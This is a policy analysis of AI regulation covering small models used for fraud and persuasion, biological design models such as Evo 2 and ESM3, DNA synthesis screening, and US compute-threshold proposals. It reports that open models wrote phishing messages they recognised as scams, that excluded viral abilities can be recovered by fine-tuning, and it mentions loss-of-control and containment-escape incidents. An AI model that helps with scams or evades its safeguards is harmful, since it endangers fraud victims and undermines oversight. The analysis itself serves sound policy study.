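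Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested models with 9 billion parameters on practical computer tasks. On one set of 100 tasks, the better small model succeeded 55% of the time at the first attempt, compared with 73% for the much larger GLM-5.2. Given 32 attempts at each task, the small model solved 84%, but it was worse than GLM-5.2 at recognising which attempts had worked. That weakness is serious for an engineer, who has to pick the right answer, but less so for a fraudster who sends thousands of messages and can see which ones get replies.

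The most direct evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, moved opinions by about 6 percentage points. The effect rose to about 9 points, as much as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, when a second model, itself a version of GPT-4o, picked the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about 1.6 points.

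The participants were paid volunteers discussing politics, which is quite different from being persuaded to hand over savings. Still, the result shows a problem with judging a small model by tests done before release, since someone else can later make it about 50% more persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but that would not deter someone spreading disinformation.

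### What the frontier duties miss

Everyday fraud falls far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The FBI's figure for a full year of reported losses from AI-related crime in the United States is below the law's $1 billion threshold for a single incident. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is more relevant to such harm because it covers manipulation of large numbers of people, but it applies only to models with systemic risk.

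A small developer could therefore follow all the frontier duties without reducing these harms. Suppose a start-up that sells a voice-cloning service tests its model for help with biological weapons, publishes a safety framework, secures the model's weights and promises to report any catastrophe. It can do all of this while a customer uses the service to impersonate people's relatives. Of the duties in the earlier example, only monitoring and incident reporting with a low threshold for what must be reported would do much about this misuse.

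A competitor might publish no framework but make customers prove that they have permission to copy a voice. That would probably prevent more fraud, yet a buyer comparing the two companies' websites could easily conclude that the one with a framework is safer. For these harms, voluntary compliance with frontier rules is a poor guide to which companies are careful, and it could use up money that a small company might have spent on checking its customers.

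Developers' choices affect how readily a model helps with phishing. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested how often eight open models produced usable phishing material on request. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 2.5% to 34% of tests, depending on the type of message, and Mistral Small 24B did so in 45% to 86%. Several models that were good at identifying phishing requests still wrote the messages, so developers cannot assume that a model will refuse to help with a scam it recognises.

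### Measures aimed at the harm itself

Provenance tools show where a piece of content came from. A developer can hide a watermark in the images or audio its model produces, and a platform or phone company can then check for it. The EU AI Act requires synthetic content to be marked, with no compute threshold. California's AI Transparency Act also requires marks, but only from providers with more than a million monthly users, so most small developers are again exempt.

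Watermarks work best against careless people using well-known services. Someone running an open-weight model can often switch the watermark off, and a victim on the phone won't see a label. If people come to expect a mark on everything synthetic, they may also trust unmarked content more than they should. Filters on a model's output have a different problem because, as Puri points out, a telephone fraud script can closely resemble ordinary telemarketing.

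Social networks can act against thousands of accounts posting in a coordinated pattern without knowing which model, if any, wrote the posts, because the pattern itself is suspicious. But their incentives are mixed. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 leaves platforms less choice by requiring them to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement doesn't help victims who are being blackmailed in private messages over images that haven't been published.

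Fraud is illegal whatever tool a criminal uses, so fraud law doesn't need to define a dangerous model. The difficulty is catching the people responsible. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind them $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. Investigators were able to identify him, an American, within weeks, but many fraud gangs work from abroad.

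Companies that carry the calls or the money are easier to regulate. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives both banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, whether or not the fraudster used a cloned voice. The rule doesn't cover international transfers or cryptocurrency, so some criminals will switch to those.

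Small models can also help defend against fraud. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) trained compact open models to recognise scam conversations in about 30 hours on two A100 chips. A bank could run such a model on its own computers without sending customers' conversations to an outside company. Puri cautions that many firms lack the money and staff for such defences, and families who receive calls impersonating someone they know have even fewer resources.

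## Biological design models

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than text, and their skills are much narrower than a chatbot's. Researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design proteins for new medicines. The same skills might one day help someone make a disease more dangerous, one of the harms lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the frontier duties. But these models take far less compute to train than leading chatbots, and laws written for general-purpose AI may not cover them at all.

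Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it predicts the next letter of a genome instead of the next piece of a word. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, built it with Nvidia and several universities, and trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that it can identify harmful mutations in human genes without special training for the task. It can also write new sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a similar model for proteins. It learned by filling in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, shape or function, so a scientist can specify some features and have the model propose the rest.

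The larger version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, is one of the largest models in its field. It took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the standard formula, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey, found training runs ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP among the few models with an estimate. Universities build most published models, although companies have a larger share of the best-known ones.

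### A threshold of their own

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological design models, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The general threshold is based on the assumption that dangerous skills come with broad ability, which takes a great deal of compute. A model trained only on biology might acquire those skills with much less. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an example from chemistry, in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it listed tens of thousands of candidates, including some it predicted to be at least as deadly as known chemical agents. No threshold designed for chatbots would have flagged the model, though its results were only predictions.

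Few biological models had reached 10^23 FLOP when the order came out. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that a Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had passed it by a factor of six, and that more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten. It also found a gap in the wording, because the lower threshold covered only models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". A developer could have trained a general model with 10^25 FLOP on every known protein sequence without having to report it, as long as most of the training data was something else.

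Compute is also a poor guide to what a biological model can do. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, compares two protein models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP to train. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature, took 2.14 × 10^20, less than 1/400 of the threshold. Rivera thinks designing proteins could create more hazards than predicting their shapes, yet the order would have covered only AlphaFold 3.

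As with chatbots, efficiency gains allow capable biological design models to be trained with less compute than the threshold. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025–2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, reports that an open competitor, Boltz-1, came out six months after AlphaFold 3. It had comparable abilities and used a quarter of the compute, which puts it at about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold.

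Regulators could base a rule on training data as well as compute. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes oversight for models trained with very large amounts of both compute and biological data, and for models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people can access. The proposal fits Epoch AI's finding that progress in the field depends more on the availability and quality of data than on compute. Regulators would have to decide which data are sensitive, which is harder than counting operations but would tie oversight more closely to the danger.

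Since President Trump rescinded the order, the nearest American threshold has been California's 10^26, about 45 times the compute that went into Evo 2.

### Why European rules may miss them

Evo 2 and the largest version of ESM3 are above Europe's lower threshold, but the Commission's guidelines normally apply that threshold only to models that generate language, images or video. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3, because "language" in the guidelines seems to mean human language and ESM3 works only with proteins. The guidelines also exclude models of "physical systems" from the rules.

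This fits poorly with the rest of the European framework. The code of practice treats biological attacks as a systemic risk, and the Act mentions biological sequences among the factors to consider when designating a model. However, the Commission can designate only a model that already counts as general-purpose.

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law — For Now*, Hopkins (2025) suggests two ways to close the gap without a new law. The Commission could say that protein and DNA sequences count as language, or use the exception for unusually versatile models and explain what versatility means in biology. Models developed solely for scientific research, including many university projects, would stay exempt.

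Neither change would do much about the models that anyone can download. Qureshi and colleagues report a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, the only open one, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, as Hopkins reports. The small model has 1.4 billion parameters, so one pass through its 771 billion training tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the threshold. Evo 2 would come under the rules, but its developers have published everything, so under the open-source exemption they would probably need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The frontier duties would apply to them only if the Commission designated the model.

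### What the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

These developers' precautions against misuse are therefore largely voluntary. The main one is data exclusion, which means removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns from it.

The Evo 2 team trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, animals and plants. It kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. The team planned to publish the model and did not want to spread an ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes that phrase from the Evo 2 paper.

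Brixi and colleagues tested whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses, and its predictions about mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were essentially random. The team then released the model's parameters, code and whole training dataset.

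EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with the open version of ESM3. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also removed potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. It kept the two larger versions on its own servers, behind safety filters.

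The evidence of the exclusions' effect is clearer than for most voluntary measures, because the company also had a version of the small model trained without them. Rivera reports that the filtered model was much worse at a prediction task involving viruses, while its general performance hardly changed.

Data exclusion does better than a generic safety framework on the four tests for voluntary commitments. It changes the model itself and targets the specific harm the model might contribute to. With Evo 2, outsiders can search the published dataset to confirm that the excluded genomes are missing. No authority would punish the team for including them next time, but the precaution is already built into the current model, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

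Data exclusion lowers a model's performance, though perhaps not by much. The loss mainly affects work with viruses, including valuable work such as vaccine design. Rivera also cites experts who think removing data can weaken a model more generally in areas where data are scarce. Because the developer accepts these losses, data exclusion is something of a costly signal.

### What happens after release

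Once the weights are public, other people can train the model on the kinds of data its makers removed. Black and colleagues did this with Evo 2 and recovered part of the missing ability. On one prediction task relevant to misuse, the altered model scored 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A tool built for that task scored about 0.8. The researchers did not test whether the altered model could write new viral sequences, and because they had limited computing power, their results may understate what is possible. They withheld some details of their methods for safety reasons.

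According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, researchers from Princeton, Scale AI and other organisations found that harmful knowledge may persist in a model despite data filtering, and that others can recover it. If so, excluding data may hide some abilities rather than prevent them, and poor results on ordinary tests could make a model look safer than it is.

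Data exclusion thus keeps the ability from casual users, though a skilled and determined group could get some of it back. But such a group could also use the specialised tool, which did better in Black's comparison, so the open model may not have been its best option anyway.

Developers could allow for this by testing the model in the form an attacker might use. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluations before release should account for what a model could gain from additional biological data. A developer would then know whether exclusion is enough or whether to keep the weights private.

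Keeping biological design models private is safer, but Rivera thinks it is out of proportion to the risk from current models. Running a model for outside users requires servers and staff that most university groups cannot afford, and biology laboratories have no good way to judge which users to trust. Rivera suggests that US national laboratories could host riskier future models, which would give small developers a publicly funded alternative to publishing everything.

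### How many models have any safeguard

Evo 2 and ESM3 are unusual in having safeguards. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reports that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguard, such as data filtering, risk evaluation or limits on access. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 3% for 375 tools. The samples are so similar in size that they may overlap, so the figures may not be independent.

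Epoch AI's 2026 survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024 found documented safeguards in 3.2%. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading chatbots, which the survey included because people use them for biology. Among the specialised biological models, about 17 (1.4%) had documented safeguards.

The true number of models with safeguards could be somewhat higher. Epoch AI used language models to read the papers, then checked by hand every biological model that appeared to have a safeguard. This removes false positives but doesn't find safeguards that the language models missed or that developers never described. Many of the biological models may also not need safeguards, because a tool that predicts how well a drug will bind to its target, for example, would probably do little to help someone cause a pandemic.

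A more useful figure would cover only the models that someone could seriously misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing biological tools have high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of those are fully open. By that measure, far fewer models are a concern, but no one can now control most of them.

The main weakness of voluntarily excluding virus data is that another team can publish a similar model trained with it. An attacker will download that model instead, so the exclusion lowers the first model's performance somewhat and does very little to protect the public. A similar model can appear quickly, as Boltz-1 did when it reproduced the abilities of a leading model within six months.

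A single developer may still matter because others adapt its models. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey are adaptations of an existing model, and 58 of them build on one family, ESM-2. If the makers of a popular base model exclude hazardous data, models adapted from it will not have been trained on that data unless someone adds it. Precautions by a few influential teams could therefore extend to many small laboratories that would never have considered them.

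### Whether present models add much risk

Researchers disagree about how much this matters yet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues, in Qureshi and colleagues' summary, that existing biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk. Rivera reports that many developers also consider the risks minimal and poorly defined. These developers point out that a design on a computer harms nobody, and that finding one that works usually takes extensive laboratory testing.

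Qureshi and colleagues are more worried. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though they describe this judgement as subjective. Small improvements at several steps can together have a large effect on the chance of success. If an attacker had a 50% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all seven would be about 0.8%. Raising the chance to 60% at four of the steps would double the total to about 1.6%.

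These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the weakest step. If the attacker has almost no chance of doing the laboratory work, better design software barely changes the total. So the disagreement is partly about whether design or practical skill limits attackers, and partly about how long that will last. Rivera thinks strict controls would be excessive today but expects models to produce more reliable designs before long, which would reduce the testing needed.

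*We need more empirical research on biological AI model* observes that catalogues can record a model's size and safeguards without showing what the model enables, and that little published work measures this directly. Until there is better evidence, excluding data is a sensible precaution for a new open model, because it is fairly cheap and nobody can recall the weights if the sceptics turn out to be wrong. The case for imposing the full frontier duties on every university laboratory is much weaker.

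### Screening orders for DNA

A digital design can't hurt anyone until it is physically made, so governments can also act at that step. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and some own benchtop machines that make it on site. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the order contains a sequence of concern. These checks don't depend on which model produced the design or how much compute was used to train it.

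Screening was voluntary in the United States for years. Executive Order 14110 then introduced a requirement for federally funded research, according to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*. Unlike the order's compute thresholds, this requirement survived the change of president. President Trump's Executive Order 14292 renewed it, and his administration's AI plan called for enforcement instead of relying on institutions to vouch for their own compliance, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

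The resulting policy came out on 5 November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, so they should apply in full by October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

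The policy covers only federally funded researchers, new machines, and sequences of at least 50 base pairs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that scientists can also alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to do much of the enforcement without enough dedicated funding. Rivera adds that screening tools need constant updating to handle sequences that AI designs from scratch.

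Congress could extend the rules to privately funded buyers. The text of a suitable law already exists, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support for screening in both parties and in the industry, but lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins expects that American rules could also spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers.

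Suppliers can screen all their customers without waiting for Congress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will, now that they must screen some. A supplier that has already paid for the software and staff could extend the checks at little extra cost, and this would make it harder for a lone expert with private money to get dangerous DNA.

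## The dispute over lowering the American threshold to 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal AI safety law with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, objects that this would burden start-ups and help the richest laboratories. Most of the public argument has been about the FLOP figure, but the proposal's test of company size does more to determine which companies would have any obligations.

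### What Anthropic proposed

The policy paper *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes a law that would cover any developer whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation.

The second condition protects start-ups well. A well-funded start-up can afford the computing for a 10^25 run, which cost about $7 million in 2024, but few start-ups spend $1 billion a year. The ten-person company with an 8-billion-parameter model would meet neither condition. DeepSeek's R1 would not be covered, however much DeepSeek spent, because it is below the compute threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold, so Moonshot's duties would depend on how much it spends.

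The spending test would also cover a laboratory that raises billions of dollars and trains a very strong model before it sells anything. Under California's SB 53, that laboratory would owe only the lighter duties because it has no revenue, but Anthropic's proposal would apply to it in full.

A covered developer would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It would publish a safety framework, certify each year that it had followed the framework, and publish a report on its overall risks every six months. It would also publish a system card describing the tests for each substantially more capable model. The developer would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, protect its models from theft, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

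The biggest addition to California's rules would be outside review. At least one independent evaluator would examine the developer's models and unredacted risk report, then publish its own opinion. Anthropic wants the government to help create a market of qualified evaluators, possibly by licensing them. It also wants some way to block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and lists several options, including government agency orders and lawsuits.

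A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked to Politico in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, describing it as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. The bill was weaker than the framework in important ways. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. Hashim also found some improvements on the main bill in Congress, including better rules on company security and on models that escape containment. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will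 rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The table draws on the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and its sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

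| | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Small company above the threshold | No duties | Publishes a report with each new model; reports incidents |
| Size test for the main duties | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
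| Outside review | Independent evaluator for every covered developer | Yearly compliance audit; a licensed evaluator only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Changing the thresholds | Yearly review | The regulator can only raise them |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Several options, including court action | Temporary order from the Commerce Secretary |
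| State laws on the same subjects | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong | Override them |

The FRONTIER Act is harder than Anthropic's proposal on start-ups that have hardly any revenue but have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. They would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Like SB 53, the bill leaves it unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original training compute as its own.

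Its size test also has a gap. The main duties apply only to laboratories that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would be exempt from them.

The bill allows the regulator to raise the thresholds but not lower them, which makes little sense for safety. It requires the regulator to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. Congress would have to pass another law to do that.

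The two proposals address different gaps in incident reporting that the Hugging Face breach exposed. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one is injured, so the breach would probably qualify if one of the models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic's proposal is more likely to cover the models because its threshold is lower, but it counts a loss of control as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A law that combined Anthropic's threshold with the FRONTIER Act's definition would be most likely to cover a similar case.

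New York and Illinois have stayed close to California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it into line with SB 53's 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The version that New York's legislature first passed also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing for the new model, whatever its own FLOP total.

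The FRONTIER Act would displace all three state laws and bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning "frontier AI" transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's November report recommended baseline standards for every AI company, but it is unclear whether the state could still apply them to developers below 10^26. If it could not, those developers would have no federal or state frontier duties. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, was the best framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

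### Sacks's objection

Sacks responded to the leaked draft on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that leading models take around 10^27 FLOP, so the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low to single them out. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* also reports his argument that rich laboratories can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

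The factor of 100 may be right for the largest training runs, but it is misleading for leading models in general. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. A threshold near 10^27 would exclude all of these models.

Efficiency gains also make 10^25 a smaller change than it looks. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 27 months, roughly the time since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If that is right, Anthropic's figure more or less restores the threshold Wiener had in mind in 2024. At the slow end of their range, however, a tenfold fall takes almost four years, and 10^25 would be too low by the same reasoning.

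Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley would be correct if the compute threshold were the only test. If the price of computing keeps halving every two years, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 will cost less than $1 million in 2030, and thousands of companies could afford one. But the framework's size test, which EconoTimes' account of his argument does not mention, would exempt nearly all of them. Sacks was attacking the draft bill, and his argument would be much stronger if the final bill weakened or dropped the size test.

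The size test could still reach more companies than Anthropic seems to intend. Like SB 53, the framework doesn't explain how to count compute when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. It also doesn't define revenue that comes from AI, so regulators would have to decide whether Airbnb's booking fees counted if a fine-tuned model handled the bookings. This question could affect more software companies as they add AI to their products. They would all be large, though, so the problem is more a reason to write better definitions than a threat to start-ups.

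Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability lets people sue after they are harmed. It normally has no exemption for small companies, so a start-up with a dangerous product could face a ruinous lawsuit under Sacks's approach but have no duties under Anthropic's proposal. Constantin notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. These apply to software regardless of the compute behind it.

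### Who would bear the cost

Regulatory capture means that an industry or company gets rules written to serve its own interests. Sacks has accused Anthropic of it since at least October 2025, when he wrote of a "strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes the argument that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source developers as competitors.

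Anthropic replies that a lower threshold would probably burden it more than its rivals. It believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, more of its models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, and lowering the threshold would subject those models to the rules while changing little for a rival whose models already exceed 10^26.

This is plausible for rivals such as OpenAI and Google, but nobody can confirm it without their compute figures. The extra burden would also be small. Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26, so a federal law with either threshold would cover the company. The lower threshold would mainly require system cards for more of its models, and Anthropic already publishes those voluntarily.

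Large companies that have trained a model above 10^25 but none above 10^26 would face the heaviest new burden, because they would go from no frontier duties to the full set. If full compliance cost an illustrative $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.1% from one earning $20 billion. Sacks is right that the cost would weigh more on smaller covered companies, although few people would call a company with $500 million in AI revenue a start-up. Companies below the size test would have no direct cost.

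The law could indirectly hurt start-ups that build on open-weight models. If it made a large developer delay or cancel a release, they would have fewer models to use. Whether that harm is justified depends on how dangerous the unreleased model was.

Safety advocates make nearly the opposite accusation about the October draft. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns, because the draft made it so hard for the government to stop one of the company's models. He traces this to Anthropic's experience with the Trump administration, which, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, effectively restricted Anthropic's strongest models in June. Both accusations could be partly true, since wide coverage with light enforcement would suit a company that already does most of the paperwork and fears an order to withdraw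 its best product.

### How many models would cross

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast with 90% confidence that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to keep rising each year. They also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

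The range for 10^25 looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models at that scale by June 2025, and developers had released about two a month during 2024. If they kept up that pace for another 42 months, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028, which is within the range. Reaching the top of the range would take more than six releases a month.

The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check, because outsiders have to estimate the compute behind most closed models. Vladimir Nesov, for example, has since lowered his original estimate for Claude Opus 4, and a count based on figures like the original one would have been too high. If other developers have also trained leading models with less compute than outsiders thought, the number of models above 10^26 may grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning expected.

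These forecasts are a poor guide to how many companies would have duties under Anthropic's proposal, because a single laboratory can release several large models a year and a small company's model would not count. The number of covered companies would depend on how many developers earn or spend enough, which grows with the AI industry and not with the falling price of computing.

### Other ways to draw the line

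The next table applies six possible rules to four imaginary developers. The large laboratories spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, and the start-ups spend and earn far less. The table shows the compute used to train each developer's largest model. The moving threshold is based on the assumption that Sacks's figure of 10^27 is the largest run so far.

| Rule | Large laboratory, 5 × 10^25 | Large laboratory, 5 × 10^24 | Start-up, 2 × 10^25 | Start-up, 4 × 10^24 |
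|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 | In | Out | In | Out |
| 10^25 plus Anthropic's size test | In | Out | Out | Out |
| A tenth of the largest run | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Company spending alone, over $1 billion a year | In | In | Out | Out |
| Capability threshold | In if the model is dangerous | In if the model is dangerous | In if the model is dangerous | In if the model is dangerous |

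A moving threshold would address Sacks's worry about small companies by keeping the number of covered models steady, but only by exempting models that are no safer than before. If one laboratory trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a rival with a model at 5 × 10^26 would immediately stop having duties for that model. Developers would also struggle to plan, because their duties would depend on a competitor's training run that might be secret. By Sacks's figure, the threshold today would be 10^26, the same as California's.

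Regulators could also cover companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for rules triggered by a measure such as a company's spending on AI research. The duties would cover the company's whole operation, including models it uses only internally, and the company could not escape them by training more efficiently. This approach would fit a leading laboratory like Anthropic, which does much of its work below 10^26, but it would still miss a start-up with a strong, cheap model.

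Anthropic's proposal would cover a company only if it meets both a compute threshold and a financial one. This would exempt a rich company that trains only small models, such as a bank with a large research budget, but it would also exempt a rich laboratory that becomes efficient enough to build dangerous models below 10^25.

Another possibility is to count users. A draft statute by Dean Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. This is a sensible measure for harms that grow with a product's popularity, such as bad medical advice, but with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, one skilled user is enough to cause the harm. A company also can't count the users of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

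Only a capability threshold could cover the start-up whose strong model was trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, about as many as DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's framework allows for one in the future, in case dangerous models come to need less compute, but leaves unclear whether the company-size test would still apply. If it did, a small company's model could prove dangerous on every test and the company would still have no obligations. Without the size test, somebody would have to find out which small models were dangerous, and the law would have to require at least a brief test from companies that are now exempt. This would impose a modest but real cost on start-ups, which the compute thresholds were meant to avoid.

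### What volunteering means while the law is unsettled

A company has reasons to adopt frontier duties when the rules may soon change, regardless of the risks its current models pose.

A company that earns $300 million from AI and doubles its revenue every year should start preparing now if it trains models above 10^25. Once the FRONTIER Act had been in force for a year, it would give a company 90 days to publish a safety framework after first meeting the size test. Anthropic's proposal would require independent evaluations within six months of enactment. The ten-person company is far below both size tests, so it has no such reason to prepare.

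Companies may also volunteer to show that no law is needed. Sacks told CBS News that safety is the developers' responsibility and that fears about AI are "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Opponents of a lower threshold can cite each developer below the threshold that publishes a good safety framework. Such examples are weak evidence for their case, though, because a law matters most for companies that do not volunteer or that miss their own deadlines, as several of the Seoul signatories did.

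Voluntary practice has more often shaped American law than prevented it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading laboratories already followed. A small company that adopts safety practices voluntarily now may therefore influence what later laws require of similar companies. If small developers publish only copies of a large laboratory's framework, legislators will have little else to work from. A short, honest report on fraud and user complaints would give them a better model.

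The least attractive motive is to raise rivals' costs. Suppose a law requires every covered company to do $20 million of safety work a year, and one of them already does $15 million of it voluntarily. The law costs that company an extra $5 million a year, but it costs a rival that did none of the work $20 million. The first company therefore gains an advantage over its rival when the duties become compulsory, even if it began the work for sincere reasons. But the strength of the rival's complaint depends on its reasons for not doing the work. If the duties prevent real harm, the rival had been saving money at the public's expense.

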